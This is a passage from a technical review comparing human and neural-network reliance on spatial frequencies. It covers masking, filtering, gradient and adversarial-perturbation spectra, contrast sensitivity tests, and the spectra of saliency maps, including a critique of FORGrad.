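Published estimates of the spatial frequencies people use for faces range from 3 to 16 cycles per face width. Kwon and Legge (2011) suggest in *Spatial frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision* that this spread may come from differences in filtering and in the faces, including whether they had hair. A study that compares a model with people should therefore apply the same manipulation to both. Comparing a model's accuracy on blurred pictures with a human masking curve would mix differences between the methods with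 differences between the model and people.

### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

The human channel comes in cycles per image, while neurons and contrast sensitivity come in cycles per degree. Converting one into the other requires the picture's visual angle,

θ = 2 arctan(w/2d)

where w is the width of the picture and d is the viewing distance. A picture 8 centimetres wide spans 8 degrees from 57 centimetres away and 3 degrees from about a metre and a half. The table converts the edges and centre of the channel to cycles per degree.

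| Visual angle of the picture | 28 cycles per image | 39.6 cycles per image | 56 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 9.3 | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| 8 degrees | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 14 degrees | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

When an image spans 8 degrees of visual angle, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image is close to Campbell and Robson's peak and to the average preferred frequencies in macaque cortex, which De Valois and colleagues put at 3.0 cycles per degree for simple cells and 4.4 for complex cells. At 3 degrees, the angle that Geirhos and colleagues used in their laboratory, the same band is well above all of these frequencies. Whether recognition and contrast sensitivity favour the same frequencies can therefore depend on viewing distance.

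The conversion also assumes that the channel stays at the same number of cycles per image when the picture changes size. Studies of letters disagree about this. Chung and colleagues report that earlier work suggested the channel is constant in cycles per letter. Similarly, Parish and Sperling describe an experiment with filtered text in which reading speed did not change over a sixfold range of viewing distances.

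*Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports how the band of spatial frequencies people use to identify a letter, called the channel, changes for letters between 0.07 and 10 degrees in size. The paper measures how densely strokes are packed by line frequency, the average number of strokes that a ruler laid across the letter would cross, divided by the letter's size. The channel's frequency in cycles per degree grew as the 2/3 power of line frequency, rather than in proportion to it as it would if the channel scaled with the letter. Halving a letter's size doubles its line frequency but raises the channel's frequency by a factor of only about 1.6. People therefore rely on finer parts of large letters, such as their edges, and on the coarser structure of small ones.

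If photographs followed the same rule, shrinking a picture from 8 degrees of visual angle to 3 would move the centre of the channel from 39.6 cycles per image to about 29. A model that receives the same 224 pixels at every viewing distance would not show this shift.

### Efficient coding

According to the efficient-coding hypothesis, vision is tuned to particular scales because evolution fitted the nervous system to the statistics of natural scenes, so that limited numbers of cells and nerve impulses carry as much information as possible. Field's argument about the bandwidth of cells was an early version of this hypothesis, and the median bandwidths that De Valois and colleagues measured fall inside his range of 0.5 to 1.5 octaves.

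In the early 1990s Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich applied a related argument to the retina. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so sending both values along the optic nerve is partly redundant. Removing this redundancy means flattening the spectrum. If the retina multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by a gain K(f), the power it sends on is proportional to K(f)²/f², which is constant when K(f) is proportional to f. Sensitivity should therefore rise with frequency. But the eye's own noise does not fall off as natural contrast does, so above some frequency further amplification would mostly amplify noise. The best filter's gain falls beyond that point, giving a curve with a peak, like human contrast sensitivity. In dim light noise should dominate sooner, which should move the peak to lower frequencies, as Campbell and Robson observed. The theory fits less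 well at low frequencies. Campbell and Robson also found that larger gratings raised sensitivity there, so some of the drop that the theory explains by redundancy depends on the size of the test pattern.

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, derive predictions for whole populations of cells. Let p(s) be the probability of encountering a stimulus value s, such as a spatial frequency. The brain has N cells and an average budget of R nerve impulses. It can choose how densely to place cells, d(s), and how strongly they respond, g(s), and the precision of the resulting code is proportional to d(s)²g(s). The problem is then to maximize

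∫ p(s) log[d(s)² g(s)] ds

subject to ∫ d(s) ds = N and ∫ p(s)g(s) ds = R. The solution is

d(s) = N p(s) and g(s) = R.

Common values get more cells, and all cells have the same maximum response. Ganguli and Simoncelli assume that cells overlap by the same amount everywhere, so tuning is narrower where cells are denser. Tuning width is proportional to 1/p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the value s. The smallest difference a person can notice is also proportional to 1/p(s).

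For spatial frequency, Ganguli and Simoncelli took p from the power spectra of 816 photographs. They summed over orientation instead of averaging, which gave a fitted exponent of 1.14 rather than about 2. With p proportional to 1/f, the theory predicts the same number of cells in every octave, tuning widths that are constant in octaves, and a just-noticeable difference proportional to frequency. They compared the width prediction with published recordings from 538 cells in macaque V1. It accounted for 48% of the variance, nearly as much as the best-fitting power law, which had two more free parameters. The predicted thresholds for telling two gratings apart closely matched published human data.

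The predictions about cell numbers are less accurate. Ganguli and Simoncelli found that measured densities depart systematically from the theory, and suggested that this may be because electrodes sample some cells more often than others. In recordings by De Valois and colleagues, the number of cells per octave rose between preferred frequencies of 0.5 and about 3 cycles per degree, where the theory predicts a constant number. Bandwidth in octaves should also be constant, but its median was 1.7 octaves for cells that preferred frequencies below 2 cycles per degree and 1.2 for those above 5. Ganguli and Simoncelli tested one rival theory, in which the brain minimizes discrimination errors, and it fitted their data considerably worse.

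Treating the power at a frequency as p, the probability of encountering that frequency, is a modelling choice, because every photograph contains all frequencies at once. The theory handles one variable at a time, and extending it to several is not straightforward.

Efficient coding explains little about the recognition channel. Ganguli and Simoncelli consider coding efficiency a reasonable goal for early sensory processing but unlikely to explain more specialized later stages. A neural population that covers every octave equally does not explain why people depend on one or one and a half octaves when they name an object.

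## Measuring which spatial frequencies a model uses

Researchers can record a neural network's internal activity and compute exactly how its output would change with each pixel, whereas studies of people rely mostly on their answers. To measure which spatial frequencies a network uses, researchers commonly add noise to one frequency band at a time, remove bands from the image, compute the spectrum of the input gradient or of an adversarial perturbation, or find the faintest pattern the network responds to. These tests can give opposite results for the same model.

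### Critical band masking

Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 trained networks on the same grey, low-contrast photographs, noise bands and 16 everyday categories as their human participants. The networks choose among ImageNet's thousand categories, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities over the ImageNet categories within each everyday category and took the everyday category with the highest average as the network's answer. They then computed each network's channel in the same way as for people.

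Networks and people differ little in the centre of the channel but greatly in its width. The fitted centre is 39.3 cycles per image for ResNet-50 and 39.6 for people, and the other networks lie between about 24 and 56. Subramanian and colleagues report a width of 1.00 octave for people. The network widths range from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Noise well above or below the human band therefore makes networks fail, though people can ignore it. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as two to four times as wide as the human channel, but the widths they report give ratios of 2.3 to 6. If the human width is instead taken as 1.43 octaves, the average of the individual fits, the ratios are 1.6 to 4.2.

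The extremes do not match the study's supplement, where the fitted curve for ViT-B is 3.5 octaves wide and the only curve near 2.3 octaves belongs to an EfficientNet. The supplement also lists the adversarially trained ResNet-50 among 12 networks that scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast pictures without noise, which should have ruled them out. The general finding still holds, because nearly all the listed widths exceed 3 octaves. But the test is too coarse to rank similar networks. Each condition had about 31 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and with only four noise strengths, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 ended up with identical curves.

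A fixed threshold of 50% can also make the channel look very wide. If a network scores 55% without noise, any noise that lowers its accuracy by more than five points makes a band look critical, so nearly every band does. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that this affects adversarially trained networks most, because they do poorly on low-contrast pictures. They repeated the test on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, using all of ImageNet's validation photographs and all thousand categories. They divided each accuracy by the same network's accuracy on the low-contrast pictures without noise. With this change, the adversarially trained networks had the narrowest channels.

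Normalization may not be the whole reason for this reversal, since Gavrikov and Keuper also changed the images and categories and included networks with stronger adversarial training. Subramanian and colleagues had tried a similar normalization on some of their networks and found nearly the same channels as without it. They decided against it because it sets a different threshold for each network. A network with 90% accuracy would have to reach 45%, while one with 40% accuracy would have to reach only 20%. The revised test's values for peak sensitivity also cluster around 1, which Gavrikov and Keuper took as a sign that this measure does not capture much.

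### Accuracy on filtered images

Filtering takes frequencies away instead of covering them with noise. Gavrikov and Keuper define a network's low-frequency bias as

B = ¼ Σ acc(c)/acc(clean), for c = 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%

where acc(c) is accuracy on ImageNet pictures after a low-pass filter that keeps the lowest c of the spectrum, and acc(clean) is accuracy on the untouched pictures. High-frequency bias is the same average for high-pass filters. A score of 1 means that the network loses nothing, and a score above 1 is possible. A standard ResNet-50 has a low-frequency bias of 0.63, so it keeps on average 63% of its accuracy.

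Results for each cut-off are more informative than an average over all four, which hides the frequencies at which accuracy drops. If the percentages refer to the highest frequency along one side of the picture, 112 cycles per image, the filters cut at about 11, 22, 34 and 45 cycles. Two of the four then remove the whole band from 28 to 56 cycles that people depend on, so a network that used exactly the human band would have a poor low-frequency score. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.2% when they removed everything above 37 cycles per image, and to 54.2% when they cut at 20. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, a standard network fell from 94.9% to 18.6% with a cut at 5 cycles, where guessing would give 10%.

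High-pass results are harder to interpret. The top octave holds little of a photograph's energy, so a picture with only that octave has very little contrast and looks almost blank to people. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection recognized only 9% of high-pass pictures on average. A network may fail on such a picture because it doesn't use fine detail, because the contrast is too low for it, or because the picture is too unlike its training photographs. The last explanation may also apply to failures on low-pass pictures.

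### The spectrum of the input gradient

Masking and filtering both require running the network on thousands of altered pictures. The input gradient gives a measure of sensitivity to every frequency from unaltered ones. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and let J be the gradient of L with respect to the pixels of an image x. Krishnamachari and colleagues call their measure Fourier sensitivity, and it rests on a short proof. The image is the inverse Fourier transform of its wave coefficients, x = F⁻¹(x_f). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x_f is J multiplied by the adjoint of F⁻¹ (its conjugate transpose). If the transform is scaled so that it preserves lengths, this adjoint is F itself. Hence

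gradient of L with respect to x_f = F(J)

and the Fourier transform of an ordinary input gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in each wave.

Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the three colour channels, transform it, and compute the share of its power at each whole-number frequency k:

P_k = Σ |F(J)(u, v)|², over waves with √(u² + v²) ≈ k, divided by the same sum over all waves except the mean

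They then average P_k over 1,000 validation images. Networks with standard training on ImageNet respond to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle of the range. The response varies with architecture, and InceptionV3 is more sensitive to low frequencies while a vision transformer is more sensitive to middle and high ones. It also varies with the training images. Standard networks are most sensitive to high frequencies when trained on CIFAR-10, and to low frequencies when trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. After adversarial training, the sensitivity concentrates at low frequencies on every dataset.

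To check the measure, Krishnamachari and colleagues added noise to the test pictures, one frequency at a time. The CIFAR-10 network made the most errors with medium-to-high-frequency noise and the SVHN network with low-to-medium-frequency noise, as expected from their gradients.

Three steps in the calculation can mislead readers. P_k is a share of the total, so two networks can have the same profile even if one is a hundred times more sensitive to its input than the other. Averaging over colour channels cancels gradients that push red up and green down at the same place. P_k is also a sum over all waves at a given frequency, and there are more waves at higher frequencies, so a gradient with equal power in every wave produces a curve that rises up to 112 cycles per image. A reader could mistake this rise for a preference for fine detail.

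### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Since the size of an adversarial change is limited, an attack should concentrate it on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this to test which frequencies networks are sensitive to in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They attacked ResNet-18 networks, some of which they had trained to resemble recordings of human brain activity, using projected gradient descent with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and kept only the perturbations that turned a right answer into a wrong one. They averaged each perturbation's power spectrum over the colour channels, reduced it to one curve over frequency, and divided by the total power. They then measured the share of power in each octave, grouping everything below 3.5 cycles per image into a single band.

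Shao and colleagues' networks all had a similar profile, with little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest. Individual networks departed only slightly from this shape. The profile hardly changed when they moved the limit to 3/255 or 5/255, used a single-step attack, or limited the total length of the change instead of the change per pixel.

The agreement between attacks is reassuring, but the attacks are not independent evidence because they all follow the input gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of attacks closely resembled the gradient spectra of the networks they targeted. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are not tied to either high or low frequencies. If training shifts a network's sensitivity to middle frequencies, the attacks against it shift there too.

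The rising profile also depends on how Shao and colleagues reduce the two-dimensional spectrum to one dimension. They describe this step as a sum over orientations in one passage and as an average in another. With a sum, even perturbations of pure random noise would have 75% of their power in the octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image. Comparisons between networks are safer to interpret than the shape of any single curve. But keeping only successful attacks complicates these comparisons, because a robust network contributes only the few images on which it failed, while a fragile one contributes nearly all the images.

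### Contrast sensitivity in networks

Researchers can also test a network on the task Campbell and Robson performed themselves, detecting a faint grating. Most networks have no output that indicates whether a stimulus is present, so the researcher has to choose what counts as detection.

For an autoencoder, a network that outputs another image, the choice is fairly natural. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) takes sensitivity to be the contrast of the grating in the output divided by its contrast in the input:

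s(f) = C_out(f)/C_in(f)

Networks trained to undo retinal noise and optical blur developed sensitivity curves like those of people, but networks trained only to reproduce their input or to adapt to changes in the colour of the light did not. The best network's curves differed from the human ones by 11% of the maximum sensitivity. This fits Atick and Redlich's account, in which the shape of the human curve comes from coping with noise. Deeper networks restored the images better but matched the human curves less well. The ratio s(f) measures how much a network amplifies a grating, but it has no equivalent of the contrast threshold below which a person stops noticing one.

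Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, tested 240 networks already trained on other tasks. They froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal activity to decide which of two natural photographs had the higher contrast. Then they replaced the photographs with a grating and a blank picture, and lowered the grating's contrast until the classifier could no longer tell them apart. For differences in brightness, the networks' sensitivity rose and then fell with spatial frequency, as human sensitivity does. For colour, sensitivity was highest at low frequencies, as it is in people. Networks trained to remove noise or reproduce images matched people best, but human-like curves also appeared in networks trained for object recognition, at depths that varied with architecture.

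Akbarinia and colleagues concluded that deep networks model human contrast sensitivity faithfully. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, object that a classifier trained to compare contrasts brings in a bias of its own. They did without one in their test of 45 image encoders from foundation models, which are large networks that other systems reuse for many tasks. They showed an encoder a uniform grey picture and the same picture with a faint grating, and measured the angle between the two resulting lists of activity, F_T and F_R:

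S = (1/π) arccos(F_T·F_R / (|F_T||F_R|))

S is 0 if the encoder responds identically to both. If an encoder had human contrast sensitivity, S would be equal for all gratings that people can barely detect, at every frequency. None of the encoders behaved this way. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled photographs, was at least more sensitive to middle frequencies than to high or low ones. OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned photographs, responded very irregularly.

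Both did better when the grating appeared on top of another visible pattern, where S rose with contrast much as human thresholds do. Cai and colleagues suggest that networks learn to handle only overlaid patterns because natural photographs contain many of them and very few faint patterns on blank backgrounds. But they chose the angle from several distance measures because it agreed best with the human data, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. They also had to assume a viewing distance. They used 60 pixels per degree, at which their pictures span 3.7 degrees, and any other value would shift all the networks' curves along the frequency axis.

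Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, can report what they see. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight small open models noise patterns from one frequency band at a time, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. They fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with

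P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

and took the contrast at which P is 50% as the threshold. The curve with the most human-like shape came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which had a correlation of 0.86 with human sensitivity. The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model reached only 0.31. A human-like shape did not go with human-like values. The two models with the highest correlations, 0.86 and 0.84, also had the largest average error in absolute sensitivity, while LLaVA-1.5, with a correlation of 0.54, had the smallest.

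Some models' answers also changed a great deal with the wording of the question. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 25 versions, replacing "pattern" with words such as "structure", "motif" or "noise". A model that tends to say "yes" will also appear very sensitive, because the fitted formula gives P(0) = 0 and so cannot represent a model that reports a pattern in a blank picture. Asking which of two pictures contains the pattern, as Akbarinia and colleagues did with their classifier, avoids this bias.

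Some evidence suggests that this kind of sensitivity matters for recognition. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added noise to or weakened one spatial-frequency band at a time in photographs from ten easy categories. Accuracy fell most when they altered the bands to which the model was most sensitive. They show this for only two models, both from the InternVL3 family and both with a clear peak in their sensitivity curves, so it is not known whether the link holds for models with flat or irregular curves.

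### Why the tests disagree

Some disagreement would arise even with a simple model. Suppose a model computes its score for "dog" by multiplying the amplitude S of each wave in the picture by a weight W and adding up the results, and that the weights follow the spectrum of an average photograph, so both W and S are proportional to 1/f.

The gradient of the score with respect to each wave is W. Since W falls as 1/f, the gradient's power is the same in every octave, as is the photograph's energy. Filtering out an octave lowers the score by the sum of WS over its waves, which is also the same for every octave. In both tests, the model would appear to have no preferred scale. In a masking test, it would instead appear tuned to low frequencies. Masking noise has the same total power in every octave, but a higher octave spreads that power over more waves. Noise with standard deviation σ therefore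 disturbs the score by an amount proportional to σ/f, so σ has to double to do the same damage one octave higher.

Noise and filtering can also give different results because a real network may react to frequencies that contain nothing useful. Adding noise at those frequencies then causes errors, while removing them does no harm. The two methods can also do different amounts of damage within a single band. In the experiment by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, noise reduced accuracy more than filtering did, although both changed the pixels by the same average amount.

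Preprocessing can affect the results as much as the choice of network. Before Subramanian and colleagues adjusted their pictures to ImageNet's usual average brightness and contrast, only 20 of the 76 networks scored above 50% without noise. A masking test without this adjustment would have excluded most of the networks, and low-contrast pictures put any network that needs high contrast at a disadvantage.

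The gradient and the other tests also involve changes of very different sizes. The gradient predicts the effect of a change δ through the approximation

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + J·δ

which holds only if δ is small. An attack with a limit of 4/255 changes each pixel by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest masking noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, ten times as much, and a low-pass filter can remove several octaves at once.

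The frequencies in a network's gradient can differ from the ones it relies on. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the gradient's power strongly towards low frequencies, which suggests that the network could do without fine detail. Yet when they removed frequencies above 20 cycles per image from their 25-category pictures, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 66% of its accuracy and a standard one kept 64%. Training with random noise also moved the gradient slightly towards low frequencies, but that network kept only 43%. They also found that training on photographs repainted in the style of paintings shifts the gradient to lower frequencies, but Gavrikov and Keuper measured a low-frequency bias of 0.56 for a network trained this way, below the standard network's 0.63.

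### Matching the test to the question

Masking is the right test for comparing a network with the human recognition channel, because that channel was measured with masking. The network should be tested on the same pictures as the people, and results with and without normalization should appear side by side. Channel widths measured with a different masking protocol cannot be compared with the human width.

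Filtering is a more direct way to predict how a model will cope with blurred or low-resolution pictures, provided that the researcher reports accuracy at each cut-off. The spectrum of adversarial perturbations is useful for studying attacks, and the input gradient gives nearly the same information with less computation. Contrast sensitivity helps show whether a model can detect a faint pattern, which is useful when the model has to judge image quality. For studying recognition, it is a poor substitute for masking, in models as in people.

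Comparing a saliency map's spectrum with the input gradient's spectrum risks circularity. Many saliency maps start from the input gradient, so the two spectra will tend to agree regardless of how the model responds to larger changes in the input. Masking or filtering gives a more independent check on whether the model needs the scales that appear in the map.

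## Measuring the spectrum of a saliency map

The steps for computing a photograph's spectrum also work for a saliency map, but the result depends on both the network and the method that made the map. Different methods give maps with different spectra for the same decision, and some blur the map as they make it.

### How the maps are made

Gradient methods start from the input gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for the class it chose, the simplest map, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) defines it, is

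M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Many researchers show only the size of the gradient at each pixel, without its sign. Computing this map takes one backward pass through the network, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if S is locally flat. Researchers have developed several variants to improve on this map.

- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value.
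- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range.
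- SquareGrad and VarGrad use the same noisy copies but take the mean of the squared gradients, or the variance of the gradients.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

Perturbation methods use only the network's outputs. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. RISE hides many random regions at once, repeats this thousands of times, and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the network was confident. These methods are slow. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024), RISE took 626 seconds to explain 100 images, compared with 0.78 seconds for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM falls between perturbation and gradient methods. It combines the activity maps of the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

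### From map to slope

Muzellec and colleagues used each method to make saliency maps for 1,000 images, mainly with a network called ResNet50V2. They took the amplitude of each map's Fourier transform, averaged it over the images and over all orientations at each frequency, and fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. They call the line's slope the "power/frequency slope", although it comes from amplitudes. Comparing it with the power slopes of photographs requires fitting the line on logarithmic axes and doubling its slope.

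Maps with large values dominate an average of raw amplitudes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the ranks of the gradient values instead of their sizes.

Gradient methods produced maps with more high-frequency amplitude than perturbation methods did, with Grad-CAM in between. The perturbation methods also tended to score better on faithfulness, and Muzellec and colleagues concluded that the extra fine detail was contamination.

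The perturbation maps are a biased standard, however, because a map built from patches or smooth masks cannot show much detail finer than the patches or masks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes three networks whose last layer is a 7 × 7 grid, which Grad-CAM enlarges 32 times. This grid has an exact limit of 3.5 cycles per image, so any higher frequencies in the Grad-CAM map come from the enlargement. The network may still have relied on much finer detail inside each cell.

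Even a gradient map can misrepresent the scale of the features that a network uses. Suppose a network responds to stripes at 40 cycles per image in one corner of a picture, so its gradient there is a wave of the same frequency. Taking the absolute value turns cos θ into |cos θ|, which has 81% of its energy in a constant level and 18% in a wave of twice the frequency. The map then shows a smooth patch in the corner with faint stripes at 80 cycles per image and nothing at 40. Its coarse structure reflects where the evidence lies and how large that region is, so it measures something different from the band of frequencies that people need to recognize objects, which is 28 to 56 cycles per image.

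### Where the fine detail comes from

To find the source of the high frequencies, Muzellec and colleagues traced the gradient layer by layer from the network's output back to the pixels. The slope of the gradient's spectrum jumped at layers where the network downsamples its feature maps and stayed stable between those layers.

Max-pooling, one way of shrinking a map, keeps only the largest value in each small block, say 2 × 2. During backpropagation, the position of that value receives the whole gradient and the other three get zero. A block with a single non-zero entry has equal energy in its average and in each of the three patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, so 75% of its energy is at the finest scale. Average pooling gives each position a quarter of the gradient, which puts all the energy in the average. Striding, the other common way to shrink a map, moves a filter several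 pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every other pixel twice and the rest once, which also leaves a checkerboard in the gradient.

Three experiments support this account. An untrained ResNet-50 had nearly the same slopes as a trained one at every layer, so the architecture alone can produce the pattern. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, high-frequency content fell, though a small rise remained at the highest frequencies. In VGG16, an older network, max-pooling with a stride of one pixel, which does not shrink the map, added less high-frequency content than max-pooling with a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

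Downsampling is not the only cause. Most of these networks use an activation function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its sharp corner makes the network's output change abruptly. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with the smooth curve

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

which approaches ReLU as β grows. They trained otherwise identical networks and summarized each gradient map by its expected frequency,

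EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the map's power at spatial frequency ω, scaled so that it sums to one. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with β = 0.9, in units of 10⁻⁴. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, had also blamed ReLU, proposing that it lets irrelevant features through, and they reduced the noise by discarding weak signals at every layer on the way back.

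*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared gradients before and after training and found that random initialization seems to have hardly any effect on the trained networks' gradients. It also used images made of one block that determines the label and one that carries no information. The gradients of standard networks spread into the uninformative block, while those of adversarially trained networks did not.

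*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) attributes grid-like artefacts in the gradients of vision transformers to the way these networks cut a picture into patches and pass information between them. With patches of 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, a pattern that repeats in every patch has energy at 14 cycles per image and its multiples, including 28, 42 and 56. These three multiples fall in or at the edge of the human recognition band, so a gradient map could appear to match human vision because of the transformer's patch size.

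### Insertion, deletion and fidelity scores

Researchers usually judge a map's faithfulness by changing the pixels that it marks as important. For the deletion score, they replace pixels with a baseline value such as grey, the most important first, and plot the network's confidence in its original answer. A low area under the curve is good, because confidence should collapse quickly. For the insertion score, they start from a baseline such as a heavily blurred copy and restore the most important pixels first. Here a high area is good. If c(i) is the confidence after i of d pixels, the area is

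AUC = (1/d) Σ c(i)

Muzellec and colleagues measure faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses the same difference but warns that partly deleted images are unlike natural ones, so a network may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the saliency map.

Muzellec and colleagues also report a fidelity score. They set many random groups of pixels to the baseline and compute the correlation between the drop in the network's score and the importance the map assigns to each group, across all groups.

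### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues proposed removing the high frequencies from the gradient before turning it into a map, in a method they call FORGrad. For each network and each saliency method they try a range of cut-offs σ and keep the one with the best average faithfulness score F,

σ* = argmax E[F(φ_σ(x))]

where φ_σ(x) is the map made from the gradient after a low-pass filter with cut-off σ. They chose σ* on 1,280 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,280 others. Their cut-offs run up to 224 cycles per image, which stands for no filtering. Since a 224-pixel map can hold only 112 cycles per image along each side, the numbers probably give the full width of the part of the spectrum that the filter keeps. For gradient × input on ResNet-50 the best cut-off was 10, which would keep only frequencies up to about 5 cycles per image.

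The table gives the scores reported by Muzellec and colleagues before and after filtering.

| Method | Faithfulness, ResNet-50 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 | Faithfulness, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (Saliency) | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
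| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

On ResNet-50, filtering brought SmoothGrad close to RISE, which scored 0.41 and took about 13 times as long. VarGrad did not benefit. The gains on ViT were mostly smaller, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to its smoother gradients and lack of pooling. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07, even though the search for a cut-off included the option of not filtering.

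Filtering the maps barely changed their fidelity score. To find out why, Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 smooth blobs placed at random and 1,000 maps that scattered the same pixels over the image. Neither kind contains any information about the network. The scattered maps had a fidelity of 0.31, not far below the plain gradient's 0.39, while the blobs had 0.14. They concluded that fidelity favours high-frequency maps. The cut-off that maximized faithfulness also did not always maximize fidelity, so the spectrum of a filtered map depends on which score the researcher optimizes.

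### The smoothing objection

A natural-looking spectrum in a filtered map does not show that the network processes images at natural scales, because a filter can give even pure noise such a spectrum. If we divide the amplitude of every wave in a noise map by the wave's frequency, the filter alone gives the map a power slope of exactly 2, the textbook value for photographs.

FORGrad's filter can leave the gradient with less fine detail than a natural image has. On either reading of the units, a cut-off of 10 removes everything above 10 cycles per image from the gradient. An image with a power slope of 2 has half its energy above 14, counting the six octaves up to 112. If the method then multiplies the filtered gradient by the image, as gradient × input does, the image adds fine detail back to the map and can give it natural statistics. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found a related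 effect with unfiltered maps, in which gradient × input and Integrated Gradients still produced maps that looked much like the originals after the trained weights were replaced with random ones.

A better faithfulness score would be stronger evidence than a natural slope, but smoothing may raise the score too. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones. FORGrad's gains fit this pattern. With random noise as the baseline, filtering the plain gradient raised insertion from 0.27 to 0.37 but made deletion slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Muzellec and colleagues found strong evidence of an effect on insertion (a Bayes factor of 11.3) but only weak evidence of one on deletion (1.8). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested three other ways of smoothing maps from hidden layers. Two raised insertion by 2.1% and 0.8% but made deletion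 11.8% and 16.2% worse. The third lowered insertion by 7.0% and made deletion 44.2% worse.

FORGrad's benefit also varies with the test. With the noise baseline, the gain for SmoothGrad shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. In an independent comparison, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) found that FORGrad raised the plain gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. They label these results as ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores equal the averages they report over four networks, including a transformer, so the results are probably averages over those networks.

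Simple blurring accounts for part of the gain. When Muzellec and colleagues filtered only the finished map, the plain gradient scored 0.28, the same as with FORGrad. SmoothGrad rose from 0.23 to 0.32, compared with 0.37 with FORGrad.

Smoothness alone does not make a map faithful, though. The random blobs had a faithfulness score of −0.018 and the scattered maps 0.041, against 0.189 for the plain gradient. The filter must therefore bring out information that the gradient already contains. Random blobs are still a weak control, because ImageNet photographs often show one large object near the centre. A blob fixed at the centre of every image would be a stronger control.

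Smoother maps are not always more faithful. In tests by Møller and colleagues on a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 0.456 for faithfulness, although people find its maps hard to interpret. RISE and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced smoother maps but scored 0.336 and 0.254. The researchers suggest that smooth explanations may be poorly suited to networks that process images in patches.

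None of these scores involves people. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximize faithfulness, so their results do not show whether a filtered map highlights the regions that people rely on.

### Artefact or true record?

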